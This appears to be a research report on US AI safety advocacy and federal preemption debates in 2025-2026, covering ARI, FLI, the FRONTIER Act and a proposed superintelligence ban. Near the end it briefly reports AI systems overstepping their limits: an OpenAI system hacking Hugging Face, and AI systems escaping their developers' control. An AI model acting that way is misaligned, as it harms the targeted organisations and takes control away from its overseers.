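Development is hard to separate from deployment, as Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He notes that the draft's definition of development covers training, fine-tuning and the decision that a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a state requires companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm in children. On paper this regulates deployment, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law really regulates development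 and strike it down. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. It held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

Bullock thought GAAIA would almost certainly override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more worried that it would also block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

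### ARI's campaign against the draft

ARI concentrated on Trahan, whose support made the bill bipartisan. In May it had started a petition in Massachusetts with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, and two youth-led groups, Encode and Design It for Us. The petition had over 4,000 signatures by the time ARI launched advertisements in her district, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. The advertisements asked her constituents to phone her. ARI's announcement stressed child safety and civil rights and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, the main subject of GAAIA's audits.

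On June 16 more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states sent Congress a letter, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. The party counts of the three letters that ARI publicised were:

| Letter | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, ten-year moratorium | 130 | 129 | 1 | 50 |
| November 2025, defence bill | 103 | 176 | 1 | 43 |
| June 2026, GAAIA | 98 | 104 | 1 | 42 |

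Republicans still made up nearly half of the signatories in 2026, even though Trump had by then made preemption his own policy. The letters show that opposition crossed party lines, but not how common it was, since there are more than 7,000 state legislators.

The June 2026 letter also overstated its case. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* quotes its claim that GAAIA would override state laws without replacing them with a federal framework. This was fair for state laws on copyright, discrimination and privacy, but wrong for frontier safety, where the draft went further than any state had.

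ARI was again one of many opponents of the draft. The House Democratic AI Commission opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. More than forty civil society groups had written to Trahan, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labour as well.

### Was the draft worth supporting?

Bullock called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had publicly proposed. But he thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. ARI also thought Congress should not pass the draft as written.

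They emphasized different points, though. Bullock worried that people who rejected the draft outright were underestimating how badly the country needed a federal law. Illinois requires audits but has little capacity to stop auditors from competing to be lenient. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but xAI can comply with a cursory one. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could fix both problems. Without a federal law, the executive branch will improvise, as it did on June 12, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

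Under the draft, CAISI could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. If so, states would have given up their laws in exchange for audits that companies could disregard. Trahan's office said it might fix this.

Carson has never opposed all preemption. During the moratorium fight, he said there was room to debate overriding a "targeted set" of state laws as part of a federal framework. Bullock would accept something similar, which he calls one-to-one preemption. Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects, and leave other state laws in place.

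Some of ARI's partners are less flexible. When they petitioned the Democratic commission together, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch said that "under no circumstances should Congress preempt states". A broad coalition is good at blocking a bill because its members only need to agree that the bill is bad. If Congress offers a deal that Carson likes, he may have to accept it without the support of some of the groups that helped him get it.

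### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which came close to one-to-one preemption. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, the use and deployment of AI, and their own purchases, along with laws that apply to everyone.

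The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its obligations grow with the developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to give a licensed verification organisation continuous access. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

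The changes won over some of GAAIA's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Encode, ARI's partner in the Massachusetts petition, called it "meaningfully better". Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, in the office's *What They're Saying*.

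ARI was less satisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. AVERI, a research group on AI auditing, praised the bill but raised the same problem. Carson also feared that courts would apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The new preemption was also permanent, whereas GAAIA's would have expired after three years. These objections suggest that ARI would accept preemption that was narrow, temporary and delayed until the federal system worked.

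His other main complaint was that developers would initially decide whether to release a dangerous model. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that has spent billions on a model has an incentive to judge those benefits to be large. The emergency powers could correct a bad decision, but possibly only after the release.

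### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has passed no law preempting state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators have been drafting their own bill, which would let the government block unsafe models but also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

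On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one. This would meet most of ARI's objections to the preemption clause. ARI had pressed her for months, but the election had also changed her position. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably write its own framework and concede less to industry.

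Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is difficult when, for example, a state demands more frequent audits by less qualified auditors. A floor also gives companies little of what they want, since California could still go further than Congress. Industry and Republicans therefore have much less reason to accept stronger federal rules, and Trump can veto the bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the veto threat should push Congress towards light regulation.

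### State work and elections

In September 2026 ARI set up a branch to work on laws in all 50 states. Its staff will look for emerging bills and advise the lawmakers behind them, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. Carson said that states could no longer be a "secondary front", since industry was already investing heavily in them. The branch also gives ARI more reason to oppose broad preemption, which would make much of the branch's work useless.

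Separately from his work at ARI, Carson started Public First in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, to support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. They meant it to counter Leading the Future, the industry election fund, which planned to spend millions opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of Carson and Stewart's operation.

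### Do donors steer ARI?

Critics say that a few billionaires use groups like ARI to set Washington's AI agenda. Politico published an influential version of this argument in 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Some critics feared that strict licensing would protect leading AI companies from smaller rivals. The Omidyar Network, another ARI donor, is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

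ARI replies that its donors have no part in running it, and its behaviour gives this some support. It wants tighter controls on when the largest developers can release a model, and it opposed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause while several other AI safety organisations were praising the bill.

But a donor can shape advocacy without giving instructions, by choosing which groups survive. Open Philanthropy funded ARI, the more moderate group, and turned down CAIP, which had a licensing bill, so Congress kept hearing only from ARI. ARI's rule against corporate money does not cover Public First. Carson can truthfully say that no AI company funds ARI, but a staffer who meets him may know that Anthropic gave $20 million to his election work.

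## Staff guides, scorecards and advertising: the Future of Life Institute

FLI has far more money than CAIP or ARI, so it can keep making demands that hardly anyone in Congress supports. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens worth about $665 million on paper. Selling that many tokens would have pushed down the price, but even a tenth of the sum would have covered CAIP's budget for about 40 years. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff across the US and Europe. It also lobbies for international rules, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons, and gives grants to other groups, including Encode, ARI's partner in the Massachusetts petition.

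In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab paused. FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) says the letter sparked Senate hearings. The letter probably helped prompt them, though ChatGPT had already made many senators curious about AI. Safety groups had no concrete policy to offer at the time, but FLI has since written many policy proposals.

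### Guides for congressional staff

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes short guides to AI policy for congressional staffers. Its *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy*, dated May 2026, covers 15 committees and lists each one's chair, ranking member, remit and some of its work on AI. This is useful because the two chambers divide the work differently. Export controls, for instance, belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate but to Foreign Affairs in the House.

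The guide is less reliable on recent events. It still lists work on the 2025 defence act, although Congress was already writing the 2027 one. It uses CAISI's old name, the AI Safety Institute, and mentions the Hawley-Blumenthal framework but not the bill the two senators had introduced eight months earlier. It also misstates the first name of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

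The Future of Life Institute's January 2025 *Policymaker's Guide* defines terms such as "model weights" and "red teaming", summarises the main proposals in Congress and describes seven kinds of risk, with cyberattacks first and loss of control over a superintelligent system second. The guide makes no requests of Congress, so it probably does not count as lobbying, but it reflects a point of view. For example, it says that bills on deepfakes had stopped short of making AI developers liable. It described President Biden's executive order on AI as current policy, but Trump revoked the order a week later.

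It is hard to tell how many staffers use either guide. Both give the email address of the same FLI employee, Hamza Chaudhry, so their main value to FLI may be that they prompt staffers to contact it with questions.

### What FLI asked Congress to do

In June 2024, a month after the bipartisan Senate group published its AI roadmap, FLI responded with detailed recommendations. It complained that the roadmap mostly told committees to think further about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) set out what it wanted them to write into law, including:

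- **Licensing:** developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would have to prove that a system was safe before releasing it. Independent auditors could block the release.
- **A federal AI authority:** it could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later, as the government's cybersecurity agency did.
- **Strict liability:** developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of somewhat less capable systems would have to show that they had not been negligent.

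These requests resemble CAIP's 2024 bill, but FLI would have started the authority inside an existing department, which would have avoided some of the delay that Mowshowitz's acquaintance feared from a new agency. FLI's auditors would also have had more power than those in the FRONTIER Act, who can only warn the Commerce Secretary about a dangerous model.

FLI suggested requiring an audit and a licence for any model that passed any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP of training computation, 100 billion parameters (weights) or 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. It did not want the rules to depend on computing power alone, because training methods improve and companies might design models to stay just under a limit.

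The last figure was far too low. Two months earlier Meta had released a small version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below the lowest threshold in CAIP's bill, 10^24 FLOP, yet the model was trained on over seven times as much data as FLI's threshold. FLI offered these numbers only as examples, and Congress could have picked better ones. But a bill that used them would have required licences for models that FLI presumably did not consider the most advanced.

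### The 2023 scorecard

FLI's governance scorecard compared 17 proposals just before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. It used 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a proposal required outside audits, limited computing power or made developers liable for harm. Peter Park of MIT did the research for the scorecard.

FLI printed ticks and crosses but no totals, so the table below adds them up for some of the proposals. The last column leaves out four criteria that a proposal could meet simply by not exempting open-source models, large language models or military AI, and by not calling for AI to replace humanity.

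| Proposal | Ticks out of 12 | Ticks out of the other 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" | 12 | 8 |
| FLI's own policy | 11 | 7 |
| EU AI Act, compromise version | 8 | 5 |
| China's AI policy | 7 | 3 |
| EU AI Act, French revision | 6 | 5 |
| President Biden's executive order | 6 | 2 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 5 | 1 |

The French revision and Biden's order tie on the full list, but the French revision scores much higher on the shorter one. Neither list is clearly the right one. The French revision would have required audits and registration but exempted large language models, the systems that most worried FLI. Someone who cares mainly about those models would rank it below Biden's order, a difference in priorities that FLI's equal weighting doesn't show.

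Stricter proposals also score better under the criteria, which don't cover whether a government could carry them out. Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, got a perfect score for a magazine essay. FLI's own policy would have required proof that the most powerful systems were controllable and aligned with human values, which no one knew how to provide. Until a new international agency existed, each such system would also have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia or China could veto an American model. The policy's only cross on the scorecard was for not limiting computing power.

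The scorecard still showed quickly what a proposal left out. A staffer could learn from it, for example, that Anthropic's policy was voluntary and had no outside audits. But it was little help to anyone choosing between bills in Congress, because it included none. It omitted even the Hawley-Blumenthal framework, which had come out the month before and called for licensing. There is no sign that anyone in Congress used the scorecard, and FLI does not appear to have published a later one that grades bills or members of Congress.

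Its later scorecards grade AI companies instead. The first, announced in *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), covered six companies. By July 2026 the index covered nine, which seven outside reviewers graded on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers gave the lowest marks for existential safety, which concerns the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently escape human control.

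Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the grades more seriously, and that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to answer FLI's survey. xAI answered that year but not in 2026, so companies apparently feel free to stop cooperating. A senator could use the grades to question an AI executive, but not to decide which bill to support.

### Protect What's Human

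FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said that several of these states were considering AI laws. All five also had Senate elections that year, which was probably part of why FLI chose them. The campaign's total budget was $8 million, enough to fund CAIP for five years. The budget for North Carolina was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine, or about 11 cents per resident.

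The two main advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters, and children riding bikes and playing guitar. Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'* that one narrator asks whether the next generation will be able to think for themselves. Another says that "the most important intelligence is human". FLI also enlisted Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

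Neither FLI nor anyone else seems to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect. The obvious test would be to poll people before and after the advertisements ran, both in these five states and in similar states without them. Such polls might have shown little increase in support for regulation, because large majorities in all five states already wanted it, according to FLI at the launch. The advertisements were more likely to make people care enough about AI to contact a politician or change their vote. But they ended with the words "regulate AI" and named no bill, so a viewer who phoned a senator's office would not have known what to ask for.

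Critics accuse groups like FLI of scaring people. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) complained in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that organisations were polling the public to find whichever messages would turn it against AI. He said warnings about extinction had mostly failed, so campaigners were moving on to subjects such as job losses and harm to children. He compared this to the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power. He did not name FLI, but its advertisements fit his description fairly well.

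Aguirre admitted to Cardinal & Pine that his warnings sounded "alarmist". He defended them by saying that companies are designing AI to replace people, at work and as companions, and that nobody outside the companies can stop an unsafe release. FLI says the campaign is "pro-human" rather than against technology.

I don't think FLI took up these subjects merely because they poll well. It had already warned in its 2023 scorecard document that AI could destabilise labour markets. But Ng is right that a campaign can mislead by what it emphasises. Someone who saw only the advertisements would have had little idea that FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence.

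### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

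Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, also describes a pause on all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

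Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is considerably broader than FLI's statement. It would count a system as superintelligent if the system could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. FLI's guide for policymakers sets a higher bar even for artificial general intelligence, which has to outperform people at virtually all mental tasks. The best models of 2026 can arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so a court might find that the bill banned products already on sale.

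Tegmark had been working with Sanders for months by then. In April 2026 he spoke on a panel that Sanders held at the Capitol with Chinese and American scientists. Hinton had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Tegmark said he thought it was higher, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*.

In September, Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that the speakers would be Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders's invitation cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic over its approach to safety. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie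 Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that after the briefing Tegmark thought Washington was finally taking the danger seriously. He called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

The briefing cannot have persuaded Sanders to propose a ban. He announced the bill on September 3, the briefing was planned for September 16, and he and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tegmark may have influenced him earlier, but Sanders did not mention FLI in his announcement. He cited AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and AI companies' promises to stop if their technology became unsafe.

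All this is very different from the blank stares CAIP got when it mentioned a ban to congressional staffers. The incidents and the warnings from inside the companies probably explain much of the difference. But CAIP was visiting offices of every kind, whereas Tegmark was speaking at the invitation of a senator who already wanted to stop the companies, so Green-Lowe could still be right about how most offices would react. While Sanders was preparing his ban, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a different AI safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people familiar with those talks thought this was the only AI safety bill with a realistic chance of passing before the midterms.
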